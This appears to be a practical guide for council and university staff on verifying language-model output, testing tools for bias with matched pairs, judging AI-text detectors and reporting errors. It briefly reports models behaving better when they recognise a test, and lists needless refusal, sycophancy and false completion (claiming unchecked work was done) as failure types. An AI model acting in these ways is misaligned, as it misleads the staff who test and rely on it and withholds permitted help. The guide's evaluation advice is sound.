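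She can also copy OpenAI's method by removing one file from a routine task and seeing whether the agent mentions that it is missing. The task should look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does at work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing the system card, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

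### When confidence can reduce checking

Any sign of doubt, such as a hedge, a low percentage or two conflicting answers, is a good reason to check. A confident answer justifies less checking only if a mistake would be easy to correct and a record for the same product and the same kind of question shows that equally confident answers are almost always right.

The officer can work out what "almost always" means from the time involved. Suppose looking up a rule takes 3 minutes and putting a mistake right takes 2 hours. Checking is worth the time whenever the chance of an error is above

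3 ÷ 120 = 2.5%

In her record, 30% of the answers given with 90% confidence were wrong. Leaving one unchecked would save her 3 minutes but lose her 36 on average (0.30 × 120). She would need to check about 120 randomly chosen answers at that confidence level and find no errors before she could reasonably think the error rate was below 2.5%. Even then, she should keep checking a few each month, and go back to checking them all if the product or the rules change.

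This calculation works only when a mistake would only waste time. A confident answer needs as much checking as any other when a mistake could make somebody lose money, a legal right or a home, or when the claim is that a piece of work is complete. If a family could lose their home because a letter gives the wrong notice period, the officer should look up the period every time, even if the last 500 answers were right.

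## Testing for bias with matched cases

To find out whether the model would have written a kinder letter to a tenant with a different surname, the housing officer needs a matched-pair test. She asks for the same letter with only the surname changed, then compares the two. She can't look up the answer in a document, as she could with a notice period.

Most biased sentences are acceptable on their own. "Mrs Hall manages well despite her poor mobility" may be a fair summary of her notes. It becomes a problem if the model would have written "Mr Hall is unable to manage" from the same notes. Reading 50 summaries of different people wouldn't reveal this, since the people also differ in age, illness and much else.

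### Running the test

Suppose the social work manager wants to know whether her summarising tool treats men and women alike. She could proceed as follows.

1. Choose one detail, in this case the client's sex, and about 20 real cases with the names removed.
2. Make a second version of each case that changes only this detail. "Mrs" becomes "Mr", "she" becomes "he", and "her husband" becomes "his wife".
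3. Run every version in a new conversation, with the same instructions.
4. Run some of the unchanged versions again.
5. Compare the facts in each pair of outputs, then the wording.
6. Decide whether any difference is justified.

The second step is harder than it looks. If the notes mention a mastectomy, the swapped version describes a different medical history, so she should leave that case out. Swapping surnames is harder still, because a surname can suggest religion or class as well as ethnicity. An office that tests names should use several for each group, so the result doesn't depend on a single name.

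New conversations matter because a model's earlier work can affect its later work. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) recommends marking each student's report in a separate session for this reason.

The repeat runs in step 4 show how much the output varies by chance. If two summaries of Mrs Hall differ from each other as much as they differ from the summary of Mr Hall, the manager has no evidence of bias.

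To compare the summaries, she can use the two-way check on each one to find missing and added facts. Then she can compare how strong the wording is, since "unable to wash" and "needs some help with washing" may lead to different amounts of care. It is best if a colleague does this after she has replaced the names and pronouns with "the client", so that the colleague can't tell which version is which.

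Using another language model to compare the answers is risky. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), three models judged the same answers to patients' questions. According to one judge, patients who wrote with little detail got more advice to see a doctor than patients who wrote carefully, while according to another they got less. Both results were statistically significant, so an office that had used only one judge would have been confident in whichever result it got.

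### 617 care records from London

The most useful study for social care is *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), by Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics (LSE). Rickman began with the records of 3,046 older people who received care from a London council between 2010 and 2020. Each record contained a social worker's description of the person's needs. Rickman kept descriptions of 200 to 500 words and removed those that would not make sense with the sex changed, including any that mentioned domestic violence.

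Llama 3, a model from Meta, corrected the spelling in each description and then wrote a version with the person's sex swapped. Software checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Rickman counted how often each word appeared in the summaries about men and about women. The original texts used the words equally often for both, so any consistent difference had to come from the summarising.

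| Model | Released | Words that appeared significantly more often for one sex |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google) | 2024 | 34 |
| BART (Meta) | 2019 | 21 |
| T5 (Google) | 2019 | 2 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | 0 |

Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any of Rickman's measures. The next table shows some of the words that Gemma used unequally.

| Word | Summaries about men | Summaries about women |
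|---|---|---|
| unable | 373 | 276 |
| complex | 167 | 105 |
| disabled | 18 | 1 |
| able | 848 | 689 |
| despite | 478 | 753 |
| text | 2,726 | 5,042 |

Gemma used both "unable" and "able" more often for men, so counting one word can mislead, and somebody has to read the summaries. The word "text" appears so often in the women's summaries because Gemma tended to begin them by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and to begin the men's by describing the person.

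One pair of summaries shows what the counts can mean for a single client. Both are based on the same notes and describe an 84-year-old who lives alone. The man's summary describes him as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's reads, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A manager with only one care visit available would probably give it to the man.

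Gemma might have invented problems for the men rather than omitted them for the women. To check, Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and compared them with the original notes. Only 18 of the 1,599,264 checks (29,616 summaries × 54 terms) found a term that was not in the notes, and 11 of those were in summaries about women. The gap therefore came mainly from Gemma leaving out women's conditions or describing them vaguely. For example, delirium, a chest infection and Covid in a man's summary became "health complications" in the matching woman's summary.

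(The 1.6 million makes invention look rarer than it was, because most of the 54 terms had no reason to appear in any given summary. Eighteen cases in 29,616 summaries is about one in 1,600, and the search could not find inventions that weren't medical terms.)

The striking pairs are extreme cases, and the gap across all the summaries was modest. Gemma used roughly 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and roughly 8% more about mental health.

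### What the study leaves open

Both 2024 models were small versions that can run on an ordinary graphics card, and commercial products may use larger and newer ones. The notes were short, whereas a real care file can cover decades. No social worker made a decision from the summaries, so the study did not measure whether women would receive less care. Rickman's argument that they might is reasonable, because councils allocate care by need and managers often learn about need from a summary. But a visit to the client could correct a mistaken first impression.

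LSE's press release for the study, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), begins by stating that over half of England's councils use language models to support social workers, which the study did not measure. A reader could easily conclude that half of English councils use Gemma, but according to the release itself, nobody knows which models councils use. The release also mentions 29,616 pairs of summaries, but there were 29,616 summaries, which make 14,808 pairs.

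Gemma and Llama 3 are of the same generation and similar size but behaved quite differently, so a council can't assume that its own product resembles either of them. In a plain-language summary, Rickman recommends that councils test the models they use.

### Could the difference be chance?

Models choose words partly at random, so even an unbiased one would rarely use "unable" exactly as often for men as for women. A simple test is to square the difference between the two counts and divide by their sum:

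(373 − 276)² ÷ (373 + 276) = 9,409 ÷ 649 ≈ 14.5

If the model treated the sexes alike, this figure would exceed 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only about one time in 20. It would reach 14.5 about one time in 7,000. The formula works here because there were as many summaries of men as of women.

It also assumes that each use of the word is independent of the others, which isn't quite true. Gemma summarised each person's notes six times per version, once for each maximum length, and notes that produced "unable" once probably did so again. In the worst case, the six runs would repeat each other and the figure would fall to 14.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.4, below the threshold. The runs were separate, so the correct figure is somewhere between 2.4 and 14.5. Rickman also compared the counts within each person's summaries, and "unable" passed that test too.

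When many words are tested, some will appear biased by chance. If an unbiased model uses 1,000 words, about 50 would pass the threshold of 3.84. Rickman corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence for each word, but a stricter test also misses more real differences. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women's decisions and 5 times for men's. The formula gives 49 ÷ 17 ≈ 2.9, which is not significant. Rickman points out that a single summary that uses "unwise" about a woman could still affect her care if the model would not have used it about an identical man.

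A small office can use an even simpler method. In an invented example, the manager's colleague compares 20 pairs of summaries and marks which summary in each pair describes the greater need. He chooses the man's summary in ten pairs and the woman's in two, and sees no difference in the other eight.

If the tool were unbiased, each of the 12 would be like the toss of a coin. Twelve tosses can come out in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. Only one of these gives 12 heads, 12 give 11 heads and 66 give 10, making 79. A split of 10 to 2 in favour of women would have been just as noteworthy, so she doubles this:

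2 × 79 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.04

An unbiased tool would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of bias, though far weaker than Rickman's. The table shows how uneven the split has to be for other numbers of differing pairs.

| Pairs that differ | Split needed to pass the usual threshold |
|---|---|
| 5 | None (even 5–0 could be chance) |
| 6 | 6–0 |
| 8 | 8–0 |
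| 10 | 9–1 |
| 12 | 10–2 |
| 20 | 15–5 |
| 30 | 21–9 |

Each pair should come from a different case. The bursary officer who ran one form ten times under each of two names learned a lot about that form but little about whether the name would matter on others.

A test this small can easily miss a real bias. If a tool favoured men in 70% of the pairs that differed, 12 such pairs would split at least 10–2 in their favour only about a quarter of the time. The manager should therefore report a split of 8–4 as "no clear result", and add more cases if she can. She should also decide in advance which details to test. If she tested ten and the tool was unbiased on all of them, there would still be up to a 40% chance that at least one appeared significant.

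### Marking

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) describes a simple matched pair. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same primary-school essay twice, changing one word in the instructions from "White" to "Black". The essay scored higher when the pupil was described as White. A single pair can't show whether the difference came from bias or from the ordinary variation between runs.

Larger studies suggest that the student's style of English may matter more than a label. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer in three ways meant to keep its content: with grammar errors, in informal English, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, told not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English, marked every version out of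 10. The table shows how many marks the essays lost on average.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal English | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The models deducted few or no marks in mathematics and programming. A marker can check an answer such as x = 4 regardless of the English around it, but it is harder to judge an argument separately from how it is written. The study used only 20 essays and no human marked the rewritten versions, so it doesn't show that the models were worse than human markers, who might also have marked the informal essays down. It does show that telling a model to ignore style is not enough, so a university that relies on such an instruction should test whether it works.

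A study of current models and real coursework gives similar but less direct evidence. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They measured 33 surface features of each text, such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure. The models' combined marks were related to 20 of these features, and the human marks to five. However, averaging the marks of three models makes such links easier to detect, and at Nottingham, one of the three universities, the machine marks did not follow the features more closely overall than the human marks did. The study did not compare groups of students, but if marks depend more on surface features, students who write a different kind of English are at greater risk of losing marks.

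The models' marks also varied less than human marks. When human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. A gap of two or three marks in a matched-pair test of a marking tool is therefore worth taking seriously.

Some checks find little bias. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested models that score French language exams and found no overall bias by gender or language background. A small bias by language background appeared only among texts on which the human raters had agreed weakly.

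### Feedback

Feedback can be biased even when the mark is not. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on 600 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The researchers added one sentence about the pupil to the instructions, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class", and compared the comments each essay received.

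When the models were told that a pupil was an English language learner, they wrote more about spelling and verb tenses and less about evidence and argument. Pupils described as Black, Hispanic, Asian or female got more praise and less criticism than those described as white or male. The word "love" was typical of comments to girls, and "powerful" appeared only in comments to Black pupils. Pupils who are never told that their evidence is weak will find it harder to improve it, but they might enjoy such comments, and a teacher who read them one at a time would probably find them kind.

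These were school essays, and the models are old; the strongest was GPT-4o. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) tested whether feedback from six models, including the newer GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed with the pupil's gender. They ran 300 unchanged essays twice to measure chance variation. Telling the model the pupil's gender changed the feedback from three models, including GPT-5 mini. The other three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no such effect.

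However, their instructions varied the type of school as well as gender. "John" attended an all-boys school, "Emily" an all-girls school and "Alex" a mixed one, so some of the difference may have come from the school. The researchers also tried swapping gendered words inside the essays. All six models' feedback shifted when male words became female, but not when female words became male. The researchers call this contrast surprising and do not fully explain it. Their main measure shows only how much the feedback changed, so a person still has to read the feedback to judge whether either pupil got worse advice.

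### College advice and admissions

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports on 243,000 answers from six models playing an American school counsellor. Each model chose one of four options about a student, and the researchers changed only the student's label. For college advice, the options ranged from going straight to work (1) to attending a good university (4).

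When the label was the only information, students labelled "low-income" scored 0.42 points below an unlabelled student on college questions, and those labelled "affluent" scored 0.47 above. The average difference across all groups fell from 0.19 points with a vague description ("hardworking and engaged in class") to 0.07 with one that included grades and attendance. An adviser can therefore give the model a student's actual results and leave out personal details that don't bear on the question.

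Giving a model the figures does not always reduce bias. DeepSeek Reasoner's answers remained just as skewed when it had them. GPT-5.2 was the least biased of the six models, with a significant difference for only one of 14 groups. The models had to answer with a single letter, so a real conversation with a student might go better or worse.

*Where Should I Study?* (2025) found a similar class divide in university recommendations from small open models. For example, the universities Mistral suggested to users described as "low-class" had a reputation score 41% lower than those it suggested to users described as "high-class".

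In admissions, the difference went the other way. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) used 30,000 artificial applicants and asked four small open models whether to admit them to 60 American colleges. The models favoured applicants from poorer families and those whose parents had not been to university, even over applicants with similar academic records. At the most selective colleges, Google's Gemma 2 admitted 27% of the strongest applicants from the poorest fifth, more than four times the rate for equally strong applicants from the richest fifth. The abstract states that asking the models for reasons amplified this preference, but the paper's statistical analysis generally found that it weakened the preference.

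A university therefore can't use a study of advice to predict how a model will handle admissions. It has to test the model on the task it plans to assign.

### AI-text detectors

Detectors that claim to recognise AI-written text score a text instead of writing one, and a wrong score can lead to a misconduct charge. They may also treat some people unfairly by mistaking their ordinary English for a machine's. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the best-known result, from 2023, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers but hardly any essays by American schoolchildren.

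According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its tool showed a significant gap only for texts below the tool's 300-word minimum. The paper also mentions anecdotes about autistic writers being wrongly flagged, but these are much weaker evidence.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. They treated the manuscripts as human work, so they counted every flag as a false alarm. One detector flagged none of the manuscripts and another flagged all of them. Professional human editing raised one detector's false-alarm rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. Wordvice, an editing company, supplied the manuscripts and employs one of the researchers. The study shows that some detectors are unreliable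 on this kind of writing, but it had no native speakers for comparison, so it can't show how much worse non-native writers fare.

A university that wants to use a detector can run it on essays its students submitted before late 2022 and compare how often it wrongly flags native and non-native speakers. Even a good result would not make a flag sufficient evidence against a student, because the detector provides no source that anyone could check.

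### When a difference is justified

Equal treatment isn't always right. Rickman accepts in a working paper (March 2025) that a person's sex is sometimes relevant to a case and that a summary should then reflect it. A model that left out a client's history of domestic violence to give everyone the same summary would summarise badly.

The office can ask whether it would write the difference down as a rule and defend it to the person who does worse. Some universities would defend the rule "We give extra weight to applicants whose parents did not go to university", so they might welcome the direction of Gemma 2's decisions. But the admissions office should choose the weight, publish it and apply it consistently. Nobody at the university decided that poorer applicants should get in four times as often, and another model, or the next version of the same one, might use a different weight.

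The models' comments to English language learners are partly defensible. The models gave these pupils more help with verb tenses, which a teacher may well want to do, but they also gave them less help with argument, which is much harder to defend. The office should look at each part of a difference separately.

No council would defend the rule "We describe men's illnesses by name and women's as complications." Before she sees the results, the manager should therefore write down which differences she would accept, because it is easy to justify almost anything afterwards.

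### What swapping a name cannot reveal

A marking tool may treat international students unfairly even if a university swaps the names on 100 essays and the marks don't change. The swap shows that the names made little difference, but an essay can reveal a writer's background without a name. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that a model could sometimes infer a student's first language from the essay alone. When the model correctly identified writers as non-native speakers, its scoring errors for them increased, and removing names before marking would not prevent this.

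To test for this bias, the university has to change the English but keep the content, as Jadhav and colleagues did. A lecturer in the subject should confirm that the rewritten essay makes the same argument, since a small change in phrasing can remove a real distinction.

Names can also be too weak a signal. Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily in place of labels, and the effects were smaller and less consistent. A tool that passes a name test may still behave differently when a student's record contains the words "English language learner", so the test should use whatever details the tool will receive in practice.

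Some unfairness affects both versions equally. If a bursary tool asks everyone for three months of bank statements, a matched pair will show no difference, although an applicant who is paid in cash may find the request much harder to meet. A tool that leaves out the carers' supplement for both Okafor and Carter also passes the test, even though it treats every carer unfairly.

The test also can't correct for bias already in the records. Rickman's pairs showed how Gemma summarised identical notes, but social workers may write different notes about men and women. If they recorded less about the women's pain, both versions of each woman's case would have the same gap, and even an unbiased summary would leave it there.

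## Naming and reporting a failure

Suppose the social work manager's test shows that her summarising tool plays down women's illnesses. She now has to tell the supplier, who won't know what to fix if she says only that "the AI is biased". Precise words would help her describe the failure, and they might also help people find errors in the first place, if knowing an error's name makes them look for it.

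### Ten scientists and a checklist

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing that idea. The team began with 68 answers a language model had written to questions about scientific papers. Two scientists commented on the answers about their own papers, and the team sorted the faults into 20 error patterns in seven groups, including hallucinations, incomplete answers and misread questions.

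They then recruited ten more scientists and engineers through NASA's Langley Research Center, all with at least ten years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. Mixtral, an open model, answered the questions using passages that retrieval software found in the papers. In a two-hour session, each participant first commented freely on the answers, then judged them using a checklist based on the error patterns. The table shows how many of the ten reported each error.

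| Error | Reading freely | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| False citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Incomplete references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Answer to a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Main point missed | 8 | 1 |
| Question misunderstood | 8 | 1 |
| Paper's content misinterpreted | 10 | 0 |
| Self-contradiction | 5 | 0 |

The last column seems to count only new finds, since all ten scientists would hardly have stopped seeing misinterpretations on a second reading.

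The paper's text gives a lower figure for citations than the table does. Five scientists found false citation details with the checklist. Three others found missing tables or figures, or facts credited to the wrong source, which brings the total to eight. The table therefore probably counts several kinds of faulty reference together, and five is the safer figure for false citation details alone. That is still a large increase on one, and that one scientist seems to have found the error by luck, because the model had got the scientist's own name wrong.

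The checklist helped most by prompting people to check whether all the information in a citation was correct, including the authors, year and title. Finding these errors took a separate task that hardly anyone had thought of doing. A question about misinterpretation added nothing, because people who had written the papers could see a misinterpretation as they read.

This is a reason to doubt that the words themselves helped, since the scientists received questions, not a glossary. Six of them had already reported hallucinations of some kind while reading freely, yet they had not checked the citations. The registrar would probably gain more from "Do the authors, year and title match the publisher's page?" than from "Watch out for fabrication".

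Nobody read the answers a second time without the checklist, so a second look may explain part of the gain. The ten scientists were also experts on their own papers, and a registrar might miss many of the errors they caught unaided. Mixtral is a small, old model, and a current product may make a different mix of errors. The scientists found the checklist tiring, too. (The paper gives its length as 34 questions but prints 31.)

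The study also did not measure how often a checklist makes people reject something sound. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) measured this with language models as judges. Without a checklist, the judges passed 80.6% of the sound answers in one set and caught 88.1% of the hallucinated ones. With ten general checks, they caught 95.0% of the hallucinated answers but passed only 41.2% of the sound ones. In a batch of 90 sound answers and 10 hallucinated ones, adding the checks would catch less than one more hallucinated answer on average and reject about 35 more sound ones. The checks penalised answers that combined several passages, which a good answer sometimes has to do.

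People may apply a checklist more sensibly than these judges did. But an office should still keep its own list short and test it on output known to be sound.

### Training people who are not specialists

Experiments that taught less specialised people about errors beforehand have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school-leavers to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it, with screenshots of hallucinations. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of the puzzles.

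| | Brief introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 56% | 49% |
| Rejected right advice | 19% | 37% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the one in the second probably isn't. The longer text, which took students about four minutes to read, seems to have made them more suspicious of everything without helping them tell what was correct from what wasn't. However, a study of 36 people could have missed a modest benefit.

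A longer, more practical course had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* describes a two-hour workshop in which French pupils aged 13 to 15 practised judging a model's answers and improving their requests. Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 of whom had attended, solved science problems with a chatbot. Some of the requests suggested to them left out important information. After using one of these, pupils who had attended asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop group also judged more accurately whether answers were correct.

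The school assigned whole classes to the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The workshop did not cover checking facts against other sources, which is most of what an overseer has to do.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues taught 20 people where GPT-3.5 fails. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and friends of those students. They decided whether they would use the model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, then learned its strengths and weaknesses and decided again. Eighteen got better at predicting its failures, and those without a graduate background in computer science improved most. The study had no control group and used the same questions both times.

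The teaching backfired on some topics. Correct predictions rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to the wrong questions. An earlier study had found that the same kind of teaching did not make people's answers more accurate. Stringham and colleagues reply that somebody can correctly distrust the model and still not know the answer, and the registrar is often in that position.

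The same paper offers two measures for deciding which failures to teach:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit it

Suppose a university chatbot has given 500 answers, of which 50 were wrong (the figures are invented).

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about deadlines | 20 | 30 | 40% | 0.67 |
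| Questions about parking fines | 3 | 3 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Questions longer than ten words | 40 | 310 | 80% | 0.13 |

Deadline questions are worth teaching first, because they account for 40% of the errors and the chatbot gets two in five of these questions wrong. Parking fines come up too rarely to matter much. A warning about long questions would cover most of the errors, but staff would soon ignore it because nearly nine in ten of those answers are right. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three, and accept that a lower minimum makes sense where mistakes are dangerous.

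A warning can also work without a course. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify images of invented tissue samples with help from a simulated AI system, which was not a language model. People were less likely to follow bad advice when told that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong than when told that 80% were correct, although the two statements are equivalent. In a later experiment, people who were warned still made more errors than people who had no AI help.

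Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people that someone can instruct a model to persuade and that the model may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning roughly halved a persuasive chatbot's effect on their political beliefs without significantly reducing their trust in generative AI generally. The result fits the earlier evidence that specific warnings work better than general ones, although people who resist a slanted answer may not have identified what it omitted.

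### A working vocabulary

Each word in this table comes with a question because there is better evidence for asking people questions than for teaching them the names of failures. Nobody has tested this list, and the examples are invented.

| Word | Plain meaning | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A false or unsupported statement presented as fact | What can I compare this with? | A letter gives the wrong rent |
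| Fabrication | The thing named does not exist | Can I find it? | A reading list includes a book nobody wrote |
| Unsupported statement | The source lacks it or contradicts it | Where is this in the record? | Minutes record a vote that never took place |
| Misattribution | A real fact credited to the wrong person or source | Who said this? | A file presents a tutor's worry as the student's |
| Omission | A needed fact is missing | What did the reader need? | A care summary leaves out an allergy |
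| Softening | The wording is weaker than the source | Is this as strong as the original? | "Refused" becomes "was hesitant" |
| Outdated answer | It used to be true | When did this last change? | A chatbot quotes last year's tuition fee |
| Misread question | A correct answer to something else | Is this what the person asked? | A tenant asks about ending a lease and learns how to renew one |
| Contradiction | Two parts cannot both be true | Do the parts agree? | A report has 212 applicants on one page and 221 on another |
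| Bias | Different treatment that the facts don't justify | Would somebody else with this case get the same? | Only some surnames get a request for extra proof |
| Overconfidence | More certainty than the record warrants | How often are answers this firm right? | "You will certainly qualify" |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user, right or wrong | What if I had suggested the opposite? | A model approves any grade the lecturer proposes |
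| Needless refusal | No answer, though the source has one | Is the answer in the documents? | A chatbot won't give the library's opening hours |
| Lost instruction | Output stops following an earlier instruction | Does the last page still obey the first request? | Names reappear in a report that should be anonymous |
| False completion | A claim to have done work that wasn't done | Where is the result? | "All 40 forms checked", when 12 would not open |

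Several terms can describe the same failure, and the narrowest is usually the most useful. An invented book is both a hallucination and a fabrication, but someone who sees it reported as a fabrication knows to search for the book. Automation bias is not in the table because it describes the reader, not the output.

### The dispute over "hallucination"

Most people who use language models already know the word "hallucination". In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 82% of participants were familiar with the concept. Many researchers would still like to replace the word.

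One complaint about the term "hallucination" is that it is vague. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) lists definitions from dozens of papers. According to one, a hallucination is any unpredictable output. Others require a false statement, a confident answer that the training data does not justify, or invented facts and references.

The other complaint is that "hallucination" suggests a mind that normally perceives the world and has briefly lost touch with it, whereas a model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that the term makes plain errors sound like quirks, and Förster and Skop argue that it helps technology companies avoid responsibility for those errors.

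NIST, the US standards body, calls one of its categories of AI risk "confabulation". In medicine, the word means filling a gap in memory with invented details, without intending to deceive. It fits the three wrong birthdays a model gave for Adam Kalai very well, but it fits the income in Mr Okafor's bursary letter less well, because the form had the right figure and the model swapped two of its digits. The word also comes from psychiatry, so it still compares the model to a human mind, and many caseworkers would have to look it up.

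"Fabrication" is plainer, and readers can tell from it what to check. But many hallucinations, like the swapped digits, don't involve an invented source or event. In a university the word is also an accusation, since a researcher who fabricates data does so on purpose. It works best in the narrow sense used in the table.

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that the right word is "bullshit". They borrowed it from Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar cares what the truth is and tries to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care either way. They call models "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". On this view a model's true answers are bullshit as much as its false ones. That is a fair warning against trusting good prose, but it makes the word little use to a checker. All of Mr Okafor's letter would count as bullshit, and the officer needs to know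 which sentences to correct.

The claim that language models are indifferent to truth is open to dispute. Training can make models more accurate and more likely to say when they don't know, and in 2025 Anthropic reported circuits in Claude that make it decline a question unless it has enough information to answer. A defender of the claim could reply that responding to rewards is different from caring about truth. An office can correct errors in its letters without deciding whether the model cares about truth.

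Emily Bender and Nanna Inie have proposed the term "undesirable output", which doesn't imply that the model has a mind. But the term covers every row of the table above, so using it would make reports even vaguer.

There is little evidence that the word used for an error changes how much people trust a model. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, compared users' comments on three kinds of error. About 18% of comments on a hallucination expressed a complete or future loss of trust, compared with 9% for a factual error. But the errors themselves differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the word alone. To test the word's effect, researchers would have to show people the same wrong answer and vary only what they call it.

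For now, an office can reasonably keep the familiar word "hallucination" for everyday conversation and ask for a narrower word in written reports.

### How users describe failures

Users apply "hallucination" even more loosely than researchers do. Of the comments Shoufan and Esmaeil collected about hallucination problems, 14% described answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant. Students also mentioned models that ignored attached files or kept returning to a solution that had already failed. One student wrote that the model "kept digging deeper" after a wrong answer.

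Researchers often sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) uses three categories: conflict with the user's input, the earlier conversation, or facts about the world. The student whose model kept repeating a failed solution would struggle to choose one. Language models also sorted hallucinations poorly, even when researchers told them that one was present. Several scored between 40% and 60% on a measure where 100% is perfect. Staff should therefore choose the category themselves rather than ask the chatbot.

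Users describe failures more reliably than they explain them. Some of the students thought a model looks up the closest entry in a database, and others blamed a bug in the code. A user who believes the database theory may report a missing record when no record was involved. It is better for users to describe what happened and let the supplier identify the cause.

Complaints also give a skewed picture of which failures are common. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots by NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Most complaints fell under "valid and reliable", a heading that covers hallucinations and most other kinds of poor performance. Complaints about fairness, by contrast, tended to describe direct personal harm.

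In *Who's Sorry Now*, 40% of comments on a biased answer called the error minor, compared with 18% of comments on a factual error. People may take bias more seriously when it affects them. An office that gets reports only from its own staff could therefore learn very little about bias against its clients.

### A list of 22 patterns

Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, offers ordinary users a much longer list. Beyer spent more than 660 hours using Claude for legal research, named 22 recurring error patterns, and wrote them up with Claude's help. Beyer's main objection is that "hallucination" lumps together failures with different remedies. Giving the model more documents may help if it is filling a gap in its information, but could make things worse if it is already drawing on irrelevant material.

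Some of the patterns are visible to any user. "Prior decay" is the gradual loss of earlier instructions in a long conversation, and "completeness illusion" is a partial analysis presented as a full one. The list also assigns each pattern a type of cause, such as "architectural" or "training artifact", which a user cannot confirm from a conversation.

The patterns come from one person's project, as Beyer acknowledges, and nobody has tested whether two users would give the same error the same label. Five predicted chains, in which one pattern would lead to another, have not appeared. The list is worth reading for its descriptions, but users choosing from 22 options on a reporting form would probably often guess.

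In one of its cases, Claude saved a file in the wrong folder and, when Beyer pointed this out, argued coherently that the folder was right. A chatbot's explanation of its own mistake is another output to check, so it doesn't belong in a report of the failure as the cause.

### Writing a usable report

Suppose a student adviser emails the registrar, "The chatbot hallucinated about appeals again." The registrar can't tell from this what the chatbot wrote or whether anybody relied on it. Here is the same complaint as a usable report, with invented details.

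| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "I got my exam mark on 3 November. What is the last day I can appeal?" |
| Output | "You have 15 working days, so the last day is 24 November." |
| Source | Assessment Regulations, section 8: 10 working days, so 17 November |
| Tool and date | Student help chatbot on the public website, 4 November 2026 |
| Type of failure | Hallucination (contradicts the regulations). Not an outdated answer, because last year's limit was also 10 days |
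| Who was affected | The student, who appealed on 19 November and was too late. The chat log shows the same answer to 14 others |
| Does it recur? | Yes, in four of five new conversations on 20 November |

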